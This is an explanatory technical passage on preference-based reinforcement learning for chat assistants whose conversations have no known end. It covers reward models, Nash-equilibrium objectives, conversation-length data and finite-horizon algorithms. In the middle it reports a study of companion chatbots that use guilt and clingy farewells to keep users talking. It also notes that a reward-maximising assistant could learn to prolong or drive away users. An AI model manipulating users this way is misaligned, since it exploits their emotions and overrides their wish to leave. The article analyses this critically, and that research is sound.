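# Preference-based reinforcement learning when interactions with a language model have no fixed end

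## Learning from comparisons, and what it means for an episode to end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which decisions lead to good results. Usually a designer sets a numerical reward in advance, and the system learns to collect as much of it as it can. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the system learns from many such choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. It became widely known through language models, whose developers ask people to choose between pairs of replies and adjust the model towards the kind of reply that people pick.

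Much of the theory behind these methods assumes that an interaction runs for a known number of steps, stops, and starts again from the beginning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) object that people's conversations with a language model usually don't follow such a schedule. Whether that matters for a given method depends on what the method uses the known end for.

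### A chat as a decision problem

Suppose someone asks an assistant to help plan a trip. The *state* is the situation in which the assistant has to act, which in a chat is the conversation so far, including the latest message. The *action* is the reply. The *transition* is what happens next: the user reads the reply and sends another message. Because nobody can be certain what that message will be, the transition is a probability distribution over next states. The *reward* is a number for each pair of state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and training a language model on human feedback changes its policy. *ATPO* (2026), a paper on medical dialogue, uses this setup, with the history and the patient's current query as the state and the assistant's whole reply as the action.

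Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the conversation got there. This condition holds automatically if the state contains the full transcript, but because a transcript only grows, the same state never occurs twice in a conversation.

A *stationary policy* chooses each action using only the current state and applies the same rule at every step. A *history-dependent policy* may use everything that has happened so far. The *horizon* is the number of steps in the problem, which can be finite and known, finite and random, or infinite. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the problem restarts. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in all or part of a run.

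To score a trajectory τ, one adds up its rewards, usually with a *discount factor* γ that makes each later step count for less than the one before:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return is the sum of the rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. With a known horizon, the sum has a last term and γ can equal 1. Without an end, a γ below 1 keeps the return well defined, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. With neither an end nor a discount, a policy that earns 1 at every turn and a policy that earns 1.5 both have an infinite return, so the return can't distinguish them.

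### Two ways to learn from comparisons

Reward functions are hard to write for the tasks people most want done. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what reward function would suit a household robot, and it is no easier to write a formula for how helpful a reply to a vague question is. Judging which of two replies is better is much easier.

The usual method turns the comparisons back into a reward. It assumes that each trajectory has a hidden return and that people tend to choose the trajectory with the higher one, though not always. The *Bradley–Terry model* makes this exact:

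P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

Here τ₁ ≻ τ₂ means that the judge prefers the first trajectory. If the two returns are equal, the chance of this is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if the first return is higher by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. The formula depends only on the difference between the returns, so adding the same amount to every return changes no prediction. The developer searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, and then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on it.

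*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the pattern for language models. Human labellers first wrote demonstrations of good replies, which the model learned to imitate. They then compared the model's outputs, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model. Finally, the researchers optimised the policy against that reward with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far the policy moves in each update. Kaufmann and colleagues see practical merit in separating reward learning from policy training, because reward learning is ordinary supervised learning, the reward model can be checked on its own, and the policy can keep learning from behaviour that nobody has labelled.

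The second method never builds a reward. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers reply y to reply y′ after prompt x. The two directions sum to 1. To compare two policies π and π′, one draws a reply from each and takes the average probability P(π ≻ π′) that the first wins. The goal is the policy with the best worst case:

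maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

This describes a game in which one player picks π, an opponent picks π′, and each receives the probability that their own policy wins. Neither side has a built-in advantage, so a player who chooses well can guarantee a win probability of one half. Nobody can guarantee more, because the opponent can choose the same policy. A solution therefore beats or ties every other policy. When both players use it, neither gains by switching, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) restates the aim as a policy that wins on average against any opponent, where "wins" has to include ties. It also notes that in practice one adds a penalty for straying from a reference model, which makes the equilibrium unique.

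Munos and colleagues show that the two methods can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. Suppose three replies have rewards of 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69). By either standard, an unconstrained policy should always give the second reply. But suppose the policy must give the first reply exactly twice as often as the second. A mixture of two thirds first reply and one third second reply has an average reward of 0.73, which is more than the 0.69 from always giving the third. Yet the third reply beats that mixture with probability 50/99. The second reply's large reward raises the mixture's average, but each win in a comparison counts the same however large the difference in reward.

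Restrictions like this are normal in a conversation, although this one looks artificial and the edge is tiny. An assistant must use a turn to find out what the user wants before it can benefit from knowing, so some mixtures of good and bad turns are impossible. Colaço Carr and colleagues propose a fix for cases where the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges. They measure preference by fitting the quantity inside the logistic formula instead of using the choice probabilities directly. Under ideal conditions, that quantity equals the difference in reward, so the pairwise solution also maximises reward.

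The case for staying with pairs is stronger if the Bradley–Terry model is false. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward then depends on which replies the judges saw. The reward scores each reply by how it compares with the others in the sample, so a different sample gives different scores. A preference function avoids most of this problem because it takes both replies as input. Colaço Carr and colleagues write that pairwise methods have consistently outperformed reward maximisation in problems with few steps, but they are summarising earlier work on short interactions, which doesn't show whether the same is true of long ones.

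### Preferences that fit no reward

A *preference margin* M(z, z′) measures how strongly a judge prefers outcome z to outcome z′. It is more convenient here than a probability because it is zero when the judge is indifferent, and swapping the outcomes flips its sign. Subtracting one half from a preference probability gives a preference margin. For example, if 70 per cent of people prefer z, then M(z, z′) = 0.2 and M(z′, z) = −0.2. A difference in rewards, M(z, z′) = r(z) − r(z′), is also a preference margin.

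The reverse does not hold. Differences in reward must add up, so A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Many reasonable judgements break this rule. Colaço Carr and colleagues take an example from the mathematician Kenneth May, who observed in 1954 that a person who weighs several features at once can easily have circular preferences. This can happen when a judge ranks three replies on three features and, in each pair, prefers the reply that does better on two of the three.

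| Feature | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Friendliness | C | A | B |

A rater might prefer output A to B for its accuracy and friendliness, B to C for its accuracy and brevity, and C to A for its brevity and friendliness. A reward function consistent with all three preferences would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Such preferences are called *nontransitive*.

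The judge in the table is one person applying a consistent but odd rule. Circular preferences can also arise from pooling the verdicts of several people, none of whom follows an odd rule. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people each rank three replies consistently. A person chosen at random from the three prefers the first reply to the second with probability two thirds, and the same is true of the second over the third and the third over the first. This is Condorcet's paradox, from voting theory. Psychologists have long argued over whether individuals have circular preferences, but a developer who pools the verdicts of many raters can encounter them even if no individual does.

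*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward can reproduce a set of majority verdicts if and only if the verdicts contain no cycle. If no pair ties, it is enough to check triples, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. A reward that reproduces who wins may still not match the margins. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 0.3, a reward can rank the replies correctly but cannot match all three margins, because differences in reward add up and the first two would put A ahead of C by 0.6.

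Circular preferences still have an equilibrium. In the table above, any policy that always gives the same reply loses to another, but a policy that gives each reply a third of the time ties with every policy. It is debatable whether an assistant should choose its answers at random. Munos and colleagues defend the mixture as closer to the diversity of the raters, and they add an argument from stability that I think deserves weight. They imagine three types of rater, each with one firm preference, which together form a circle. If the first type is slightly rarer than the others, a fitted reward puts one reply slightly ahead, and the policy that maximises this reward always gives that reply. If the first type is slightly more common, the policy always gives a different reply. In both cases, the equilibrium moves only a little away from equal thirds.

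### Tokens, turns and sessions

So far, an outcome has mostly been a single reply. When an outcome includes several replies, we have to decide what counts as a step, and in a chat there are three options.

The fastest one counts *tokens*, the words and word fragments a model writes. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard description. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition involves no chance, because the new token joins the end of the text. The reply stops when the model picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit set by the developer, so the end of a reply is always clear.

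The second clock counts *turns*, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The state jumps between replies because the next user message arrives all at once. *Turn-PPO* (2025) links this jump to noisier estimates of a state's value when training proceeds token by token. *SeeUPO* (2026) instead treats the complete reply as the action. A task with one turn is then a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step, and only a task with several turns is a full Markov decision process. Much of the work on human preferences uses the bandit setting, as Munos and colleagues explicitly say theirs does, and the question of when the interaction ends hardly arises there.

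The same policy can be described in tokens or in turns, because the probability of a full reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves that both descriptions give the same total reward if rewards and stopping rules are identical and there is no discount. The last condition matters because, with a discount of 0.99 per token, everything after a 300-token reply would count for about a twentieth of its value, so future rewards would count for less after a long reply than after a short one. From here on, time is therefore measured in turns unless tokens are specified.

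Papers that treat a whole utterance as one action can still make different assumptions about when an episode ends. The theory in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assumes a fixed number of turns, while the earlier *ArCHer* (2024) starts from an infinite horizon with a discount.

The longest time scale is measured in *sessions*, the separate conversations that one user has with the assistant over days or months. If nothing carries over between sessions, each one is a separate episode. If the assistant keeps a memory, or if a bad answer today makes the user ask less tomorrow, the episode continues past the end of the session. The dispute over known ends is mainly about turns and sessions, where the user decides when to stop.

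### Answer now or ask first

Clarifying questions show why it matters where an episode ends. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, address a common annoyance in which someone asks about "football" and the model answers about one of the two sports without asking which they mean. They suspect that the labelling causes this. Raters usually see a conversation and rank candidates for the next reply only, so a complete answer based on a guess looks better than a question the user has not yet answered.

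Their remedy is to continue the conversation before judging it. A simulated user answers the clarifying question, the model replies again, and the label depends on whether this final reply matches what the user meant. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. Across three base models, this raised F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missing answers, by 4 to 5 per cent over standard labelling. In a separate test, models trained this way were also 3 per cent more accurate in deciding when to ask. The questions were short factual ones and the users were simulated, so the cause of the original habit remains a conjecture. The labels also take into account only one exchange after the question, so a question gets no credit for any benefit in later turns.

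A toy problem has this same structure without the language. A user brings a new request at every turn. The assistant can answer immediately or ask once about the user's general preferences, such as how much expertise to assume. Asking uses up the turn but improves every later answer.

| What the user wants | Action | Worth | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | Answer | 1 | Still unclear |
| Unclear | Ask | 0 | Clear |
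| Clear | Answer | 1.5 | Still clear |

The values are invented for easy arithmetic, and a single reward function can represent them. An informed answer scores 0.5 above a plain one, a plain answer scores 1 above a question, and an informed answer scores 1.5 above a question, which is the sum of the other two gaps. Any difficulty in this example therefore comes from time, not from circular preferences. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model and sees only single turns will choose the plain answer over the question 73 per cent of the time, which is the bias that Zhang and colleagues suspect.

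*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a test of clarification over several turns, also gives the model a choice between clarifying and answering, and counts both answering too early and asking too late as errors. It specifies the correct choice for each turn in advance, but the toy problem has no such answer key. The toy problem's only decision comes while the user's wishes are still unclear, so a stationary policy is just the probability of asking at each such turn. A history-dependent policy could, for example, answer twice and ask at the third turn. The best policy depends on how many turns remain, which the table does not show.

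## How conversations and agent runs end in practice

In the toy problem, asking a question subtracts 1 on the current turn and adds 0.5 on every later turn, so it produces a net gain only if more than two turns follow. An assistant that knew the length of the conversation could apply this rule exactly. Colaço Carr and colleagues list six earlier lines of work on pairwise preferences, all of which assume a finite horizon. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) also object to fixed episodes and add that an interaction can become arbitrarily long. Both papers assume that interactions have no fixed end and build their mathematics on that, so the evidence for it has to come from records of use.

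"No fixed end" combines four claims: conversations vary in length, the length is not available to the model in advance, the model's behaviour changes the length, and the next session does not always start afresh. Some of these cause more problems than others. For example, if lengths varied but every user stated theirs at the start, a finite-horizon method would still work, with a different horizon for each conversation.

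### How long conversations last

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to OpenAI's chat models in exchange for permission to record what they typed. The conversations averaged 2.5 turns, but only about 41 per cent went beyond one turn, so the median conversation was a single question and a single reply. The same paper reports an average of 2.0 turns for LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million real chats.

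Three other collections come from different settings. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) analyses roughly 88,000 ChatGPT conversations that people posted on the site ShareGPT. *PIPPA* (2023) contains chats with characters on Character.AI, a companion and role-play service. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,000 real chats with a card-delivery support agent at Nubank, a bank with many customers in Brazil.

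| Conversations | Median | Long ones |
|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT access (Zhao and colleagues) | 1 turn | 3.7% go beyond 10 turns |
| Bank support (Alcobaça and colleagues) | 3 turns | 95th percentile is 10 turns |
| Shared ChatGPT chats (*Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*) | 3 to 5 turns | Some exceed 350 turns |
| Character chats (*PIPPA*) | 10 turns | Longest is 11,491 turns |

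The ShareGPT analysis counts each message separately, so the table halves its figures. If *PIPPA* does the same, its reported median of 10 turns becomes 5, which is still several times the median for free ChatGPT access. Its reported mean is 40 turns, four times the reported median, because a few very long conversations raise the average. A developer who set the horizon to the mean would choose a length that most of these conversations never reach.

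None of these collections is a fair sample of all use. People probably share the chats they find interesting, and a free service attracts visitors who want to try one question. Newer data show the same gap between shared and recorded chats. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, counted user replies to the assistant's answers in English-language chats that run into 2025. Publicly shared conversations averaged 6.9 replies, and those in a newer edition of WildChat averaged 3.3. Both averages exclude conversations in which the user never replied, so they overstate the typical length.

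Within a single collection, conversation length depends on what the user wants. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports an average of 3.1 turns for tutoring and for questions about health and fitness, compared with 1.4 for translation and 1.1 for making an image. A one-turn horizon is roughly accurate for translation and images, so the finite-horizon assumption does little harm there. A fixed horizon would be wrong for many tutoring users, and tutoring is also where an early question about the user's level could help most.

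### How long agents run

An agent is a language model with tools, such as those for editing files or running programs. It can take many actions after each user message, so counting turns misses most of what it does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, similar to an ordinary chat, but each user message led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 12 actions per message for users whom a classifier rated as experts, and about five for those it rated as novices.

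The time an agent spends on one turn varies even more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, at least 60 times the median, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the fall: the user base had doubled, and people had returned to more tightly defined work after the holidays. Whatever the reason, the changes show that a horizon fitted to one month's users could be wrong for the next month's.

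Some runs far exceed these figures. Anthropic also reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A project like this has a natural end, when the proof checker accepts the proof, but nobody knows beforehand how many steps that will take.

The agent decides when many turns end. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of stops. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of these stops), while 13 per cent were to clarify a vague request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also end turns by interrupting, which new users did in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent.

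### What a model could predict about the end

A model can partly predict a conversation's length from what has been said so far. A request to translate a sentence suggests a short chat, while a second message from the user suggests a longer one. In the WildChat figures, 59 per cent of conversations last one turn and the overall average is 2.5 turns, so the other 41 per cent average about 4.7. An average of 1.5 more turns therefore follow the first turn, but if the user sends a second message, an average of 2.7 more follow the second.

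This happens because the data include people with different purposes. Those with a quick question leave early, and the people who remain tend to have longer tasks. If every turn had the same 59 per cent chance of being the last, about one conversation in 7,500 would go beyond ten turns, but in WildChat about one in 27 did.

In the toy problem, the difference is enough to change the best decision. Suppose that users arrive and leave as they do in WildChat, and that a question doesn't affect whether they stay. Asking at the first turn gains 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 on average but loses 1, so the assistant should answer. Asking at the second turn gains 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.35 on average and also loses 1, so if the user comes back, the assistant should ask. To find this plan, the assistant needs to know when users tend to leave, but not when a particular conversation will end.

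Users seldom announce that they are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2 per cent of chats with Cleverbot, an early chatbot. The figure was 11.5 per cent for Flourish, a well-being app, and 11.8 per cent for a study in which people talked to a GPT-4-based companion every day for a week. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of some of the longest.

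These were companion chatbots, which people treat somewhat like friends. Users of a search or coding assistant may have even less reason to say goodbye. A farewell also comes too late to help the assistant plan, because by then it has already chosen whether to use the early turns for questions or for answers.

### How the assistant's behaviour changes the end

For at least one kind of chatbot, the replies affect when users leave, so a developer cannot treat conversation length as a fact about the users alone. De Freitas and colleagues showed this in an experiment where 1,161 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six prepared messages, which the researchers assigned at random. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

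After a neutral farewell from the chatbot, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. After the four other replies, which included an appeal to guilt and a role-played attempt to grab the user's arm, they sent between 0.93 and 1.59 messages. Because people were randomly assigned to the replies, the wording of a single reply caused these differences.

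De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in short chats on six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies to the goodbye used some form of emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, used none. Because the users were simulated, the audit doesn't measure how often real users encounter these messages.

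A longer conversation isn't necessarily a better one. In the experiment, curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant kept writing after a manipulative message, and about three quarters of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave. In the toy problem, every answer is worth at least 1 and the total ignores the user's wish to stop, so an assistant trained to maximise the total would be rewarded for anything that kept the user typing.

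Ordinary logs are less direct evidence of the same point. According to *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations in which users gave feedback on a reply averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for the whole collection. Part of that gap exists because a user can't comment on a reply before the second turn. Still, some conversations are long because the user had to correct the assistant. Short conversations are just as ambiguous. Some people interrupt Claude Code because they have received enough help, whereas others give up. When coding sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19 per cent of them with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

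Sometimes the assistant ends the conversation. Some chat products let the model close a conversation with a persistently abusive user, and a support agent leaves when it transfers the customer to a human. Alcobaça and colleagues compared a new language model with the old one in Nubank's card-management agent by giving each to different customers. The new model raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human support by 8.8 percentage points. This figure doesn't measure how many turns the sessions took, but the change in how they ended came from ordinary service, with no attempt to keep customers from leaving.

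### Where one interaction stops and the next begins

In the data so far, a conversation is whatever appears in one chat window. This definition is convenient, but it doesn't guarantee either condition a true episode requires: that the task ends with the chat, and that nothing the assistant did in it affects the next one.

One chat window can contain several unrelated tasks. The analysis of ShareGPT suggests that its longest conversations were long because users kept using the same window after finishing a topic. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) examines what happens when a system discards earlier context within a chat. It sorts user messages into new requests, feedback on the last reply, and continuations of earlier work. Discarding the assistant's earlier work did the most harm on continuations, because the user was still relying on it.

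The same paper tests Gated Reset, which decides at each turn whether to clear the context. With GPT-5-mini, its gate opened on 78 per cent of new requests, but also on 63 per cent of continuations. So even a system built to find the breaks in a conversation did not separate new tasks cleanly from old ones. It is less certain whether its decisions were good, because the evidence comes from AI judges, which did not all agree, and no humans rated the results.

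One task can also extend over several windows. Many assistants keep a memory, usually notes about the user that the system adds to the model's input in later sessions. If the assistant notes on Monday that a user is a nurse, that action changes the state in which Tuesday's conversation starts. In their audit, De Freitas and colleagues opened new accounts or fresh chats because an app might remember an earlier conversation.

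Users remember earlier sessions even when the software starts afresh. In a further experiment, the tactics that extended a conversation also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. A method that treats each session as a separate episode would count the extra messages but not the later sessions lost when users leave. The experiment measured stated intentions, not actual departures, so this loss is plausible but its size is unknown. Training can teach a model to avoid it only if the objective extends beyond one session.

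Service operators can't always tell which messages belong to the same conversation. Zhao and colleagues' server gave them single turns, which they joined into conversations by matching the text, IP address and browser details. Anthropic has no reliable way to group API requests into sessions, because each customer's software sends them separately. There is little direct data on how much one session affects the next, so this part of the argument relies mainly on how the products work.

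### The context-limit objection

A serious objection is that no interaction can continue forever, because every language model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, and every user or company has a spending limit. A theorist can therefore choose a horizon N that no conversation exceeds, and treat a conversation that ends early as staying in a "finished" state with zero reward until step N. This is mathematically valid and turns any conversation with a limit into a finite-horizon problem.

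But an assistant can know that a conversation will end by turn N without knowing at which turn it will end. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), a test of long-term memory, uses generated conversations of several sizes, and those of 128,000 tokens average 107 turns. If an assistant planned the toy problem for exactly 107 turns, it would ask its question at once, because the question would gain 0.5 on each of the 106 later turns. However, 59 per cent of WildChat's users would leave after that question without having received an answer.

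Adding the "finished" state corrects the mistake only if the developer also knows how likely users are to enter it at each turn. The best plan then depends on those probabilities and hardly at all on N. The companion experiment shows that the probabilities also depend on what the assistant says. The limit makes the problem finite but doesn't provide the information that a known end would.

Most chats end well short of the context limit. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that nearly 60 per cent of WildChat conversations and over 90 per cent of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain fewer than 1,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of a 128,000-token window. Its own conversations are longer, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, with some beyond 10,000. The objection is stronger for agents, which fill their context with files and test results. Even for agents, a token limit doesn't fix the number of turns, because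 messages vary in length. At the typical message lengths in *ThoughtTrace*, a 128,000-token window would hold about 220 turns, twice as many as in the generated chats.

The interaction can continue after the context window is full, because a system can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. The longest chat in *PIPPA* has 11,491 turns. At only 20 tokens per turn, it would come to about 230,000 tokens, more than chat models could generally read at once when the dataset appeared in 2023. A spending limit doesn't have to end the interaction either, since a user can buy more credit or wait for next month's allowance.

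However, two different conversations can have the same summary, and the user may then react differently to the same reply because of something the summary left out. The next state no longer depends only on what the model can see, so a policy that works from the summary may do worse than one that remembers everything.

Conversations do end at a fixed limit when a developer imposes one in training or testing. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on WildChat with a maximum of 2,048 tokens and split longer conversations into several, so the model learned from breaks that no user had chosen. Alcobaça and colleagues tested Nubank's agent with simulated customers and a maximum of eight user turns. A quarter of the simulated chats stopped at exactly eight turns, and the median was six, compared with three for real customers. The simulated chats were therefore typically too long, yet the limit also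 ruled out the one real chat in twenty that lasts ten turns or more.

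## What finite-horizon algorithms use the known end for

Simulated chats stop at eight turns because a developer chose that limit. In the theory of preference learning, such a limit is part of the problem's definition. The algorithm is given the number of steps, H, before it starts and uses H in several places. Some uses require only that every run eventually stops, while others require knowing in advance exactly when it will stop. The difference matters in practice because the length of a chat is known only after it ends.

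### One round of learning

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, set out a procedure that later theory has largely kept. Learning takes K episodes, and each episode goes as follows:

1. The environment returns to the same starting state.
2. The algorithm chooses two policies and runs each of them for H steps.
3. A judge looks at the two trajectories and picks the better one.
4. The algorithm updates its estimates of how the judge compares trajectories and how the environment responds to actions.
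5. It uses these estimates to choose the next two policies.

When choosing policies, the algorithm has to balance performing well now against learning more. Early on, many preference functions fit the recorded verdicts about equally well, so Chen and colleagues keep all of them. A policy remains a candidate if its estimated chance of beating each rival, plus an allowance for uncertainty, is at least one half. The algorithm runs the pair of candidates whose comparison is least certain, because a verdict on that pair is the most informative.

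The known end first affects what the judge compares. The preference function takes two trajectories of exactly H steps each. It is undefined for a three-turn chat paired with a nine-turn one, so both must end after the same number of turns.

The objective depends on H as well. Chen and colleagues define the best policy, π*, as one that wins at least half the time against every other policy when both run for H steps. They assume such a policy exists, and Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that one always does, because π* may choose its actions at random. However, the best policy for one value of H can lose to another policy when H is different.

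The algorithm receives feedback only once per pair of runs, after both are complete. With H = 4, the judge reads eight replies and returns a single bit, which doesn't show which reply determined the choice.

Finally, the guarantee counts restarts. It puts a limit on the *regret*, which is the total amount by which the policies used so far fall short of the best one:

Regret(K) = sum over k = 1, …, K of [P(π* ≻ πₖ) − ½] + [P(π* ≻ πₖ′) − ½]

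Here πₖ and πₖ′ are the two policies that the algorithm runs in episode k. If the best policy beats each of them 60 per cent of the time, the episode adds 0.2 to the regret. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret is at most roughly the square root of K multiplied by a factor that depends on H and on how complex the problem is. With a hundred times as many episodes, the limit on the average regret per episode is therefore about ten times smaller. But an interaction that never restarts is a single episode, however many turns it contains, and at K = 1 the limit is too loose to be useful.

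Restarting also makes the comparison fair, because both policies face the same opening. Chen and colleagues note that the starting state can instead come from a fixed probability distribution, which reasonably describes new users arriving with different requests. But if one policy gets a user planning a trip and the other gets a user debugging a program, the preference may reflect the requests as much as the policies. A developer can avoid this for a single reply by generating two answers to the same prompt, but for a whole conversation the same user would have to go through it twice. A simulated user could replace the real one, but then the policy learns to suit the simulation.

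### Planning back from the last turn

Algorithms most clearly need to know the end in advance when they plan. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) assume that every state and action has a hidden reward, and look for the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps. Their first algorithm works backwards from the last step, using a simulator that can start from any state. At the last step, it compares the available actions in every possible state until it is confident which is best. At the step before, it tries each action, follows it with the choice it has already made for the last step, and asks the judge to compare the results. It repeats this process for each earlier step until it reaches the first.

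In each state, a *dueling bandit* algorithm decides which actions to compare. Such algorithms look for the best of several options using noisy pairwise preferences.

The toy problem shows how this works when H = 4 and the user's wishes are unclear. On the last turn, answering is worth 1 and asking is worth 0, so the assistant should answer. With two turns left, answering twice is worth 2 and asking first is worth 1.5, so it should still answer. With three turns left, asking first and answering first are both worth 3. With four turns left, asking first is worth 4.5 and answering first is worth at most 4, so the assistant should ask.

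A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model and reads all four turns prefers the run that opens with the question 62 per cent of the time. If H drops from four turns to two and the judge values each reply as before, the figure falls to 38 per cent.

Xu and colleagues also assume that the states divide into H separate groups, one for each step, so that the state identifies the step. A chat transcript has this property because it shows how many turns have passed. With a fixed H, the number of turns passed also determines the number left, but in a real chat it does not.

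Their second algorithm has no simulator, so it has to reach each state by acting. To test a particular state, it assigns an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn how to reach it. Once there, it tries one action and follows its current plan to the end. It then has to reach the same state again and try another action before it has two trajectories for the judge. Every attempt begins with a reset. To reach the same state twice in a chat, a user would have to type exactly the same messages both times.

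This second algorithm found better policies than two earlier methods on two small test problems. One was crossing a grid of 16 squares, and the other was a randomly generated problem with five steps. The tests used preferences generated by a Bradley–Terry formula instead of human judgments. The results support backward planning when the horizon is short and its assumptions hold, but they don't show whether it works for long conversations.

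Comparisons cannot detect a constant added to every reward, but this is harmless when all runs have the same length. Suppose the fitted reward in the toy problem is 2 too low on every turn, so a plain answer scores −1 and an informed answer scores −0.5. Every four-turn run then loses 8 points, so their ranking stays the same. If users can leave when they like, however, each further turn lowers the total, and a policy trained on this reward would benefit from driving them away.

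### Looking for a policy that no other beats

Even when a hidden reward exists, comparisons can favor the policy with the lower expected reward. Xu and colleagues describe one policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise earns nothing, and another that always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but a judge who always picks the run with the higher total prefers it only one time in ten. With such a judge, preferences among three policies can even form a cycle. Xu and colleagues rule out both problems by assuming that the policy with the higher expected total is always more likely to be preferred, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in expected totals.

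Purely pairwise methods search directly for a policy that no other policy beats, without using a hidden reward. According to Wang and colleagues, this is the same as maximising reward if a reward model describes the judge and every action has a deterministic result. In a chat, the user's next message is uncertain, so the two aims can differ.

Colaço Carr and colleagues write the pairwise objective in a form that covers several of these papers:

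maximise over π the minimum over π′ of E[M(τ, τ′)]

Here τ is a complete H-step history produced by π, τ′ is one produced by π′, M is the preference margin between τ and τ′, and E is the expectation over all randomness. This is the game that Munos and colleagues defined for single replies, with whole histories replacing the replies. Both π and π′ may depend on the history.

The change makes the game far larger. Suppose an assistant has only two possible replies at each turn and the user has two possible responses. A plan must specify a reply for each possible sequence of responses. A five-turn plan therefore contains 31 decisions, and there are about 2.1 billion such plans. With a sixth turn, there are about nine quintillion.

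Xu and colleagues set this objective aside because finding a solution usually requires handling exponentially many policies, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own algorithm is computationally inefficient. Still, with a fixed H and finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many plans, so the classical minimax theorem for finite games guarantees that a solution exists. With no last turn, there are infinitely many plans, and proving that a solution exists requires a different argument.

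Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid listing the plans. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), learns from runs of the current policy. One way to solve a two-player game is to train two rival policies against each other. But the two players here have the same options and the same chance of winning, so Swamy and colleagues prove that a single policy playing against itself is enough. Each round of self-play has four steps:

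1. The current policy runs several times from the start, each time for H steps.
2. A judge or a preference model compares each trajectory with the others.
3. Each trajectory receives a reward equal to the share of the others that it beats.
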